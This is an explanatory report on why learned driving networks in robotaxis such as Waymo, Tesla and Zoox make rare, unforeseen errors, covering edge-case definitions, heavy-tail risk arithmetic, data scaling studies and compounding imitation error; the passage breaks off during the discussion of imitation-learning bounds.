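# Rare and Unpredictable Errors of Learned Driving Systems in Self-Driving Cars

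## How self-driving cars use learned intuition

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. Sensors measure the surroundings many times a second, and software uses the measurements to plan a path for the next few seconds. Engineers once wrote much of that software as explicit rules. Neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, now perform most of its tasks without consulting a written rule for each case. Their fast judgment, drawn from patterns in data, can reasonably be called "learned intuition", since the nearest human comparison is a practised driver's feel for traffic.

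Learned intuition lets thousands of cars drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. It works well in ordinary traffic but occasionally produces an error that none of its engineers foresaw. Knowing which parts of the driving a network has learned, and what it learned them from, helps explain both.

### A cyclist beside a parked van

A car is travelling down a city street at 30 miles per hour. Ahead, a delivery van is stopped at the kerb, half in the lane, and a cyclist coming up behind it will have to brake or swing out into the car's path in two or three seconds. A human driver slows down almost without noticing. Many driverless cars do the same through a chain of steps, which Amazon Science describes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as perception, prediction and planning. The description is a few years old and details will have changed, but it is unusually concrete.

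Self-driving cars use sensors to observe their surroundings and learned networks to interpret the readings. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Zoox adds infrared cameras, while Tesla uses neither lidar nor radar. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains that Tesla's Cybercab has eight cameras and a network that estimates the size and position of objects from the video. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into a set of objects with properties.

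That is how the van becomes "vehicle, stationary" and the cyclist becomes "cyclist, moving at 12 miles per hour". The network has learned to tell the two apart, but people chose the categories. People also decided that a Zoox car should carry a detailed map of speed limits, junction layouts and traffic signals, so the software can look these up instead of working them out.

For prediction, Zoox's software redraws the scene from above as an image with about 60 layers, each holding one kind of information. One layer might mark pedestrians who are holding a phone, because they tend to behave differently. People designed the layers, but a network has learned to predict from the image a range of possible paths for every moving thing, with a probability for each. For the cyclist, it might assign 70 percent to swinging out, 25 percent to slowing behind the van and the rest to something else. The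 forecasts reach about eight seconds ahead, and the network recalculates them every tenth of a second. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers about 107 metres in eight seconds and a little over one metre between forecasts. A Zoox engineer recalls that prediction began as three files of hand-written rules of thumb, which deep learning later replaced.

Planning then picks a path, such as slowing down behind the cyclist or moving left if the oncoming lane is empty. Companies differ most in how much written code they keep at this step. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a learned model generates the path and a separate layer checks it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer tests each proposed path against the limits of physics and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.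 Waymo calls the checking layer "AI-based", so it isn't entirely written code either. Zoox has a similar collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with its main software. Its job advertisement for a *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* describes the system as a mixture of deep learning and geometric algorithms that people can interpret.

### Where the judgment comes from

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, and so is the output. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful. For driving, the simplest way to do this is imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded scenes.

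For each recorded moment the network proposes a path, and the training program compares it with the path that the human drove. The size of the disagreement is the loss. In a basic form, averaged over N recorded scenes, it is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f_θ(s_i) − a_i‖²

where s_i is what the sensors recorded in scene i, a_i is what the human driver did, and f_θ(s_i) is what the network proposes when its weights have the values θ. Suppose the human passed the cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare and the network's path leaves 0.5. The gap of one metre, squared, adds to the loss. The program works out for every weight whether a small increase or a small decrease would shrink the loss, moves all of them slightly in the better direction, and repeats this over millions of scenes.

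Prediction networks train in much the same way, but labelling is easier. Kai Wang, who directs prediction at Zoox, told Amazon Science that the team needs no hand labelling because the recordings already show where things went. If a cyclist swung out, the next few seconds of the recording show it.

No one writes a rule such as "leave cyclists a metre and a half" into a learned driving network. If the trained network leaves that much room, the behaviour comes from weights that also serve many other purposes, so engineers have no single line of code to read or correct. To change the behaviour, they change the examples or the loss and train the network again. In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, Tesla says that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and that the outcome does not fit "traditional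 rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla had an interest in saying this because it was asking for exemptions from those regulations, but the statement accurately describes what training produces.

Learned driving systems are seldom trained by imitation alone. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving, but its driverless cars have now driven far more miles than those recordings cover. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties for its actions. This exposes the network to the results of its own actions, which imitation alone does not do. A network trained only by imitation can let small errors compound or pick up shortcuts from its data. People design the rewards for reinforcement learning, but the network's way of earning them emerges from training, and its weights are no easier to interpret.

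### Separate modules or one network

The chain in the cyclist scene is a modular system, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning and a defined handover between them. A great advantage of this design is that engineers can read what each part passes to the next. After a near miss, they can check whether the software detected the cyclist, whether it predicted the swerve, and what the planner did with that prediction.

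The handovers also lose information. A cyclist who glances over one shoulder is probably about to pull out, and most drivers recognize this. If no layer of the image records the glance, even a good prediction network can't use it. Modules also become harder to maintain as their number grows. Waymo uses the phrase "modular spaghetti" to describe systems from the years when the industry had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights.

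An end-to-end system removes the handovers. Engineers train it as one network, from sensor data to planned path, so anything in the video, including the glance, can influence the steering. InsideEVs describes version 12 of Tesla's software as this kind of system, which takes in raw video and outputs acceleration, braking and turning. Wayve, a British company, has built its whole approach on the idea. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says Wayve relies on neither high-definition maps nor hand-coded safety rules. In City AM's *Wayve*, a company executive sums up the older method as "if this, then that".

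Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told InsideEVs that end-to-end learning suits common driving but is "horrible at handling rare events". This is one expert's opinion, and the software he was discussing is now several versions old, but he was criticizing the method rather than a particular release. Waymo, which competes with Tesla and so is not a neutral judge, makes the related objection that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reached a decision.

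Modular and end-to-end designs have become more alike. The parts of Waymo's model pass each other strings of numbers whose meaning is learned, and training adjusts the whole model at once, as in an end-to-end system. The model also outputs descriptions of objects and road layouts that people and checking software can inspect. Modular systems can use machine learning instead of hand-written rules within each module. Waymo (2021) reported that perception, behaviour prediction and planning all used machine learning. So even if engineers can read what the modules pass to each other, every module can still rely on learned intuition, and they can see that the planner chose badly without being able to see why.

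### The comparison with fast and slow thinking

Psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the division of human thought into System 1, which is quick, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. One of Kahneman's examples of System 1 is driving on an empty road. The self-driving industry has adopted this language. Waymo labels the two components of its model "Think Fast and Think Slow", and Tesla complains that European rules prevent its software from performing "intuitive and safe actions".

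The comparison between a driving network and a practised driver's intuition largely holds. The network produces its output in a fraction of a second, based on resemblance to earlier cases rather than step-by-step reasoning. Neither the network nor the driver can fully explain why one cyclist looked likely to pull out and another did not.

The word "intuition" misleads about what lies behind the network's answer. Missy Cummings, an engineer who served as senior safety adviser at the US road safety agency NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a driving network makes a statistical guess at the next steering input, much as a language model guesses the next word, and cannot "understand" the situation or the unobserved factors that a person would weigh. Most of her point holds whatever "understand" means. Suppose a van's rear doors are open and a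 ramp is down. A person expects somebody to come out backwards with a trolley because they have moved house or taken in deliveries, perhaps without ever having met the situation while driving. A network trained only on road recordings can learn that connection only if enough of them contain it. The difference also shows in how much practice each needs. A learner can pass a driving test after some tens of hours at the wheel, while Zoox trains its prediction system on millions of miles of sensor data.

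Cummings was writing before companies began adding general-purpose models to their cars. Waymo's slow component is a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text. It can use some knowledge from outside driving, for example to suggest a detour around a burning vehicle even when the lane beside it is clear. But Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, so the fast component handles the second-by-second driving.

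### Who is responsible, and where

Two kinds of product use this technology, and public discussion often confuses them. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human watches the road and takes over when necessary. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, and no human driver is responsible. On the scale published by the engineering body SAE International, driver assistance that handles both steering and speed is Level 2, and a driverless taxi is Level 4. The levels describe how responsibility is divided. Tesla stresses that they don't measure the software's capability, and classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2 although it changes lanes, takes roundabouts and turns at junctions by itself. The distinction matters for rare errors because, with driver assistance, an attentive human may catch a mistake before it does harm.

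An automated driving system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which it has approval to drive. Regulators can shrink this domain. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles removed the state's freeways from Waymo's domain on November 11, 2026, after incidents that included three cars entering a construction closure.

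Even within its operating domain, a driverless car can request advice from a person elsewhere while its software continues to drive. This is called remote assistance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes an example from Austin, Texas. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, although the bus's red lights were flashing, and the car drove on.

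### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo, by far the largest American operator, serves 15 US cities. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June.

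Tesla started later and is growing fast. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and later began offering rides without them, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares Tesla's best week, 558,000 driverless miles in October, with Waymo's weekly average of 3.90 million in the spring. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced tracker that puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. Tesla's learned software still does most of its driving with a human in charge, however. Owners have covered over 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, about 24 times Waymo's driverless total.

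The other services are smaller or harder to compare. Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, after driving 3 million miles (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). The federal exemption that allows this covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026). Wayve's rides in London, which began in September through the Uber app, still have a licensed driver at the wheel. The trial covers up to 15 cars for one year (Nordqvist, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, 2026). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go has carried passengers in driverless cars since 2022, first in Wuhan and Chongqing, and in 2024 the company presented its own large learned model for Level 4 driving.

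## What an edge case is and why rare cases add up

Waymo's driverless cars drive several times as many miles in a week as most people do in a lifetime, so they often encounter situations that a human driver may never meet. Engineers call the troublesome ones edge cases. They disagree about what the term covers, which matters because a company that blames a failure on an edge case is usually suggesting that nobody could have expected it.

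### Rare on the road or rare in the data

In the industry, an edge case usually means something odd that rarely happens. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. According to the same article, robotaxis' trouble with school buses is not an edge case, because school buses are relatively common.

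Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything that is missing or too rare in the training data, however often it happens on the road. A school bus is therefore an edge case for a car trained on too few of them, even though American children ride them every day. Night driving can be an edge case for the same reason. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a collection of difficult scenes that includes night driving because 88 percent of the recordings came from daytime.

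Something unusual can also be irrelevant to driving. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of difficult driving scenes, counts a clip as valuable only if the unusual element clearly changes how the car has to drive, for instance by making it brake, wait or take another route. A disco ball rolling across the road would therefore count, but not one on the pavement beside it.

An edge case also doesn't have to be extreme. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They don't count this as an edge case if the software handles it without special design work. A light haze that a human driver would barely notice can be one if it makes the car's perception fail.

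Koopman goes further in a recent essay, claiming that any mistake by an automated car, equipment defects aside, shows by definition that it has met an edge case. That seems too strong, because a network can be trained on many examples of a situation and still handle it badly if the loss rewarded the wrong thing. A definition that covers every mistake also can't help explain any of them. The narrower definition is more useful because someone with access to the data can check whether a case fits it by counting the examples.

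### Four ways for the data to fall short

Koopman explains the idea with a chart on which every training scene is a point. Similar scenes lie close together, so recordings from dry days form one cluster and recordings from wet days another. People usually assume that a network will handle any new scene that falls inside a cluster.

Some scenes fall in the gap between clusters. For example, a network trained only on dry and wet roads may treat a road that is damp just after rain, but has no puddles, as either. Other scenes lie far from every cluster, such as a frozen or flooded road when the training data include neither. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a test car in Australia that had trouble with kangaroos because it estimated distance by assuming that an animal's feet are on the ground. Engineers call both kinds of scene out-of-distribution, meaning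 unlike the network's training data.

An event can also be missing from the data only because it is rare, even though it belongs to the conditions the data were meant to represent. Koopman compares this to a lottery. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what they pay will probably conclude that there is no grand prize, since the odds of winning it are 1 in 292 million and the chance of finding a winner among a million tickets is about 0.3 percent.

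Driving data can also miss rare events. If an event happens on average once in M miles, the chance that a recording of n miles misses it is about e^(−n/M). *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 5.6 million miles of human driving recorded at Waymo. An event that happens on average once in 10 million miles has a 57 percent chance of being absent from a collection of that size, and if it does appear, it probably appears only once.

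Finally, an edge case can be a new combination of familiar things. Twenty features that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness, roadworks or a child on the pavement, give 2^20 combinations, a little over a million. The forum post *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* describes this geometrically, as the number of corners of a space growing exponentially with its number of dimensions.

Koopman's stop-sign examples are a good test of the definition, because any good driving dataset contains thousands of stop signs. In one example, a person stands beside a stop sign with a hand on the post. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, the person is a construction worker holding a stop sign on a paddle, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the paddle to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a red octagon, and the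 main difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If the data contain few roadworks, the second scene is an edge case of the combination kind.

The sign on the side of a school bus means "stay stopped" when its arm is extended and nothing when the arm is folded back. A fleet could easily record thousands of buses with the arm folded and very few with it extended. The extended arm could then be an edge case in Koopman's usage, but never in the disco-ball usage. A failure alone doesn't show that a situation was an edge case. The Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, so an outsider can infer little from the incident about how many buses were in the training data.

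A student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it is a harder case to classify. The software should treat the student as a pedestrian and ignore the sign, but it might do the reverse. Depending on how one describes the scene, this is either a far outlier, because no one in the data wore such a shirt, or a new combination, because pedestrians and stop signs are both familiar.

Defining an edge case as a situation with too few examples has a real weakness, because someone has to choose what to count. A dataset with plenty of stop signs may have only a handful held by a person standing in the road. Investigators know which description to count after a failure, but there are far too many to try beforehand. The definition is therefore better for explaining errors than for predicting them.

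### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

Any single edge case may be so rare that it hardly seems worth the trouble of fixing. The difficulty is the number of them.

Suppose there are ten hazards a car can't handle, and it meets each one once per 100,000 miles. The rates add up, so the car has a bad event once per 10,000 miles (10 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000). If engineers fix nine of the ten hazards, the rate falls tenfold, to one bad event per 100,000 miles.

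Suppose instead that there are a thousand hazards and that the car meets each of them once in 10 million miles. The total is again one event per 10,000 miles (1,000 × 1/10,000,000), so a passenger couldn't tell the two cars apart. But if engineers fix a hundred of these hazards, about eleven times as many as they fixed in the first car, 900 remain and the rate only falls to one event per 11,111 miles, which makes the car barely safer than before.

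Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, compared two cars. One meets 100 kinds of surprise, each once in 100 million miles. The other meets 100,000 kinds, each once in 100 billion miles. Both average a million miles between surprises. The second car faces what statisticians call a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many kinds of rare event together make up a large share of the risk. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each of the first car's kinds of surprise about ten times, but only 1 percent of the second car's. Fixing that 1 percent raises the second car's average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

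Koopman named this limit in a position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, which he announced in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Its target was the habit of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. With a heavy enough tail, he argued, that process might never make a car acceptably safe. (How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe is a separate problem.)

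How much rare cases add up depends on how heavy the tail is, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". If there were a thousand hazards that each turned up once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met each one about 27 times in their first 271.3 million driverless miles, and engineers would have few left to discover. If there were 100,000 hazards that each turned up once in 100 billion miles, the cars would have met about 271 of them, and more than 99,700 would remain. If mileage grows in step with Waymo's planned fivefold expansion, its cars will drive roughly a billion miles a year, which in the second case would uncover only about 1 percent of the hazards annually.

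A company could use its own records to find out which world is closer to the truth. I. J. Good developed a statistical rule, from an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of past events whose kind has occurred exactly once. After Koopman's billion miles, each of the two cars has had about a thousand surprises. Hardly any of the first car's surprises are of a kind seen only once, but about 990 of the second car's are, so the second car's next surprise will almost certainly be new. Koopman similarly recommends tracking how often new edge cases arrive. He adds that a long period without new ones means only that driving more miles has become an expensive way to look for them. Sorting surprises into kinds still requires judgment, for the same reason that the T-shirt was hard to classify.

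Real hazards occur at different rates. Koopman's rule of thumb is that the most common 10 percent of edge cases cause 90 percent of the problems. On those figures, fixing that 10 percent would make a car ten times safer, but each further fix would help very little. A fleet could therefore improve quickly for years and then appear to stall.

The sums don't account for events that come in clusters, which could make matters worse. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that Halloween puts novel-looking pedestrians in front of a whole fleet on the same evening, before anyone can produce a fix. The sums also assume that fixing one hazard does nothing for the others, and *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes the same assumption about rare problems in general. This is fair for a hand-written rule, but a network that learns to stop for one strange object may get better at stopping for others. Much of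 the dispute about data is about how often that happens.

### Why more data may help slowly

A learned system can handle a new hazard only after the hazard has appeared in training often enough to change the system's weights. Meeting it once, which this report has so far treated as sufficient, is not enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the training can take far more data than the hazard's rarity would suggest. The essay appears on the website of Mobileye, which sells driver assistance and self-driving systems.

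They analyse a small network that learns from a stream of examples. Nine in ten examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, just as a driver behind a stopped van might reasonably wait or go round. The recording shows only one of the two, as if chosen by a coin toss. The remaining examples are of many rare types, each with one right answer. The training program adjusts the network's weights after each example, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

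A rare type of case that occurs with probability p at each training step appears about pT times over T steps. Every appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to pT.

The noise comes from ordinary driving. Suppose the network has already learned that drivers behind the van wait half the time and go round half the time, which is the best prediction it can make. Each recording of a driver who waits still pushes the weights towards waiting, and each recording of a driver who goes round pushes them back. These pushes cancel on average but not exactly. As in a random walk, T of them typically add up to a distance proportional to √T. If the inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of that distance affects the weight that matters for the rare type, so the noise grows as √(T/d).

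The ratio of signal to noise is then

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

and the network can learn the rare type reliably only when this reaches about 1, which requires

T ≈ 1/(d p²).

If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, that comes to a billion examples. The rare type will have appeared a thousand times by then.

The essay combines two separate reasons why many examples are needed. Seeing a type of example once takes about 1/p examples, a million in this case, regardless of other factors. The ambiguity of ordinary driving multiplies that number by 1/(dp), here another factor of a thousand, but only when p is smaller than 1/d. For more frequent types, waiting for an example takes longer than overcoming the noise, so the noise hardly matters.

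The next step is to add up all the rare types. Rank them from most to least common and suppose that the i-th has a probability proportional to i^(−β). This is a Zipf distribution, after the linguist George Zipf, who studied such patterns in word frequencies. The closer β is to 1, the heavier the tail. Suppose also that the network has learned every type more common than the i-th and gets the rest wrong. Its error rate ε is then the total probability of the rest:

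ε = Σ p_j over all j ≥ i, which is proportional to i^(1−β).

Turning this round, i is proportional to ε^(−1/(β−1)), and so the next type that the network has to learn has a probability p proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting that into T ≈ 1/(d p²) gives

T ∝ 1/(d ε^(2β/(β−1))), or, for a fixed d, ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

For β = 2, the power of ε is 4 and the error falls as T^(−1/4). For β = 1.25, the power is 10 and the error falls as T^(−0.1). If we account only for rarity, T ≈ 1/p. This halves the powers of ε, so the error falls as T^(−1/2) for β = 2 and T^(−0.2) for β = 1.25.

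| Zipf parameter β | What slows learning | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rarity alone | T^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 2 | Rarity and ambiguity | T^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.25 | Rarity alone | T^(−0.2) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.25 | Rarity and ambiguity | T^(−0.1) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

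Ambiguity squares the factor, but a heavy tail makes the factor large even without ambiguity, as the third row shows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare their results with a "classical" rate of T^(−1) rather than with the rate for rarity alone, which makes the contribution of ambiguity look larger than it is. They chose the values 2 and 1.25 as illustrations and give no measurement of β for driving hazards, although the answer is extremely sensitive to β.

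### How far to trust the derivation

The network in the derivation has one hidden layer and learns from one example at a time by the simplest form of gradient descent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that larger batches would give a similar result and conjecture that deeper networks would do worse, but they don't demonstrate either. Companies train their networks differently. Waymo's researchers, for instance, used batches of 512 examples, step sizes that shrink during training, and AdamW, a method that adjusts the update size for each weight. All of these change how noise accumulates. The derivation may still hold with these changes, but its exponents aren't a reliable forecast for a real car.

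A less obvious assumption probably matters more. The right answers for the rare types in the construction can be set independently and at random, so learning one doesn't help with any other. On the road, learning to handle one rare situation can help with another. A person in a dinosaur costume and a person carrying a mattress are both people, and the car should avoid hitting either.

The essay's conclusion also serves Mobileye's commercial interests. The essay criticizes the strategy of scaling up an end-to-end system by collecting more data, which Mobileye's rivals pursue, and closes by directing readers to Mobileye's own "Meteor agent" as a way round the problem. That commercial interest is a reason to check the argument but does not justify dismissing it.

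One check turns up a mistake. As evidence that learning really is this slow, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models, according to which, they say, error falls as T^(−α) with α below 0.1. They calculate from this that cutting an error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take 10^20 times as much data. The Chinchilla result comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted this formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens (pieces of words):

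L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The exponent for data is 0.28, and it applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size.

The figure below 0.1 looks like an earlier one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula with no constant, L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13/D)^0.095, and found an exponent of 0.076 for model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits both exponents to them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) later fitted the Chinchilla formula to a different body of text and found an exponent of about 0.35.

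With the corrected exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold reduction takes about 14 million times as much data, rather than 10^20 times. That is still far too much to collect, but neither number deserves much weight, because loss on the next word is not a crash rate and nobody has tested these formulas over anything close to such a range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to training runs that used less compute, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. The predictions got worse as the gap widened.

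Other mechanisms could also explain slow learning in language models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the data-scaling exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly extra context makes the next word more predictable, and how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance. Its predictions agree with the trained models without assuming any noise from ambiguous common examples.

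The Mobileye argument still holds as a warning, but the size of the problem is uncertain. As long as a network has to be trained on examples of each kind of hazard, the extra data needed because hazards are rare is hard to avoid. Ambiguity could plausibly increase the amount of data needed further, but no one has yet shown this in a driving system.

### What larger datasets have achieved

Researchers at Waymo, NVIDIA and the Chinese car maker Li Auto have studied the question more directly by training driving networks on more and more data.

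Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 networks with 900,000 to 118 million weights, using data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of road users' movements in a scene and predicted the next eleven seconds. As the researchers increased the computing budget, and with it network size and the amount of data, the loss fell smoothly, following a power law plus a constant.

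The networks then went through a closed-loop test, a simulation in which the system's own actions change what happens next. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car collided with something or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell along a similar curve. This is good evidence against any claim that more data and computing power have stopped helping, and it is more relevant to driving than a lower loss would be, because the simulation includes the consequences of the car's decisions.

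It provides much less information about rare cases. The computing budgets spanned a little over two orders of magnitude, which Baniodeh and colleagues caution is too narrow a range to establish a power law for failures. The failure count also includes driving that was merely timid or pushy, as well as collisions. The constant in the formula is hard to interpret too. It implies that some failures would remain at any scale, but the researchers don't know whether it reflects real unpredictability in traffic or faults in the experiment, such as overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene.

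One of the Waymo researchers' results lends Mobileye some support. For the same computing budget, the best driving network had about 50 times fewer weights than the best language model, so it needed far more data for each weight. The researchers suspect this is partly because so much driving data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight, and a network needs a lot of data to learn less common behaviour.

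Other groups saw the gains shrink. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based system at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that reducing the error in predicting the car's position three seconds ahead by 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3 percent about 29,000, and by 5 percent about 273,000. The true figures may be higher, because their formulas tended to underestimate the hours needed. An earlier fit predicted 4,793 hours for an accuracy that took 8,192. However, a larger network matched the smaller one's best result with 63 percent less data, so the apparent limit of the data was partly due to the size of the network.

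In NVIDIA's closed-loop tests, on two stretches of highway with little traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger study, run with Li Auto, that used more than 30,000 hours of data. The gap between the network's path and the human driver's fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so halving the gap takes about 40 times as much data. In simulation, the scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recorded demonstrations.

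Waymo's failures may have kept falling when NVIDIA's didn't because the Waymo networks received the positions of road users as ready-made inputs and were made larger as the data grew. NVIDIA's network had to work from camera images, in a simulator whose pictures differ from real ones, although adjusting the training images for this difference did not end the plateau. Naumann and colleagues partly blame imitation learning, which does not expose a network to its own errors during training. None of the three studies isolated events that happen once in millions of miles.

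### Choosing and making data

If ordinary driving drowns out the rare cases, one remedy is to raise their share of the training data. In the Mobileye formula, making a rare scene four times as common in that data cuts the required T by a factor of 16. Even if only the effect of rarity itself is counted, T falls by a factor of 4.

Zheng and colleagues tried this by adding examples of two kinds of scene that their network handled badly, while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. One kind, joining a main road from a side road, had only 643 examples, about 0.03 percent of the data. Raising this to 2,569 reduced the average error in the path by about a quarter. The other kind was a lane change, and raising its examples from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced the error by a third. Achieving the same reductions with unselected data would have taken a large increase in data. The error was again measured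 as distance from the human driver's path, so the result doesn't show that the car would have had fewer accidents.

Someone has to find the clips first. Motional, another robotaxi company, said in January 2026 that less than 1 percent of its fleet's data is useful, according to Tech Brew. It has built a machine-learning system to search for that fraction. *nuReasoning* used a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score 30-second clips from 1 to 10 for rarity and danger. Tools like these make searching recordings much less work, but they can't find an event that no car has recorded.

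Generated data partly fill that gap. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a method for converting videos from many sources into the multi-camera format that a driving network needs, including scenes of police officers or construction workers directing traffic by hand. A network trained on these scenes together with NVIDIA's recordings did better in closed-loop tests of rare situations than one trained without them. The improvement came from covering more kinds of situation, not just from having more clips. Still, people have to choose which videos to convert, so the method covers only hazards that somebody has filmed or thought of.

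The most encouraging evidence is that a network can sometimes handle types of scene missing from its training data. Zheng and colleagues removed two types: steering round an obstacle at highway speed, and waiting to make a turn. With 50,000 demonstrations of other driving, the network did worse on the missing types than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the network did better on the highway obstacles than on some of the scenes from its training. It had apparently learned fast driving from some recordings and low-speed obstacle avoidance from others, and combined them. Neither the heavy-tail arithmetic nor the Mobileye construction accounts for this kind of transfer.

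It is unclear how far this ability to blend skills extends. Steering round an obstacle on a highway blends two familiar skills, and the right response lies somewhere between them. With the worker's paddle, however, the familiar parts all suggest stopping and then going, but one small detail means the car should stay stopped. A network could be very good at blending and still get that wrong, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test such a case.

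Olson of May Mobility thinks that trying to collect every edge case fails because there are too many kinds of rare event. Koopman also doubts that data will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and notes that retraining on a known weakness doesn't always work. But he also says that companies never needed to catch every edge case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. It is still unknown whether more data can achieve that. Finding out would require measuring how a car's handling of events that occur once in ten million miles changes as its training data grow, and a collection of 5.6 million miles probably contains no more than one example of each kind.

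## How learned driving goes wrong and why the errors are hard to foresee

Gaps in the training data explain many failures of learned driving, but not all. Any large driving dataset contains thousands of turns at junctions, yet current networks often fail simple turns in simulation. Some errors come from how a network learns, and these can baffle people because no human driver would make them.

### Small slips that grow

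Imitation learning trains a network on scenes that human drivers encountered, but once the network drives by itself, its own actions determine which scenes come next. This can cause compounding error, in which one mistake makes the next more likely. For example, if the car takes a bend slightly wider than a person would have, the next camera image comes from a position that is rarer in the recordings, so the next steering decision is a little more likely to be wrong too.

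Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose a network picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, and each bad step costs 1. Over T steps, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result, the network's expected cost exceeds the human expert's by at most roughly

min{T, T²ε}.

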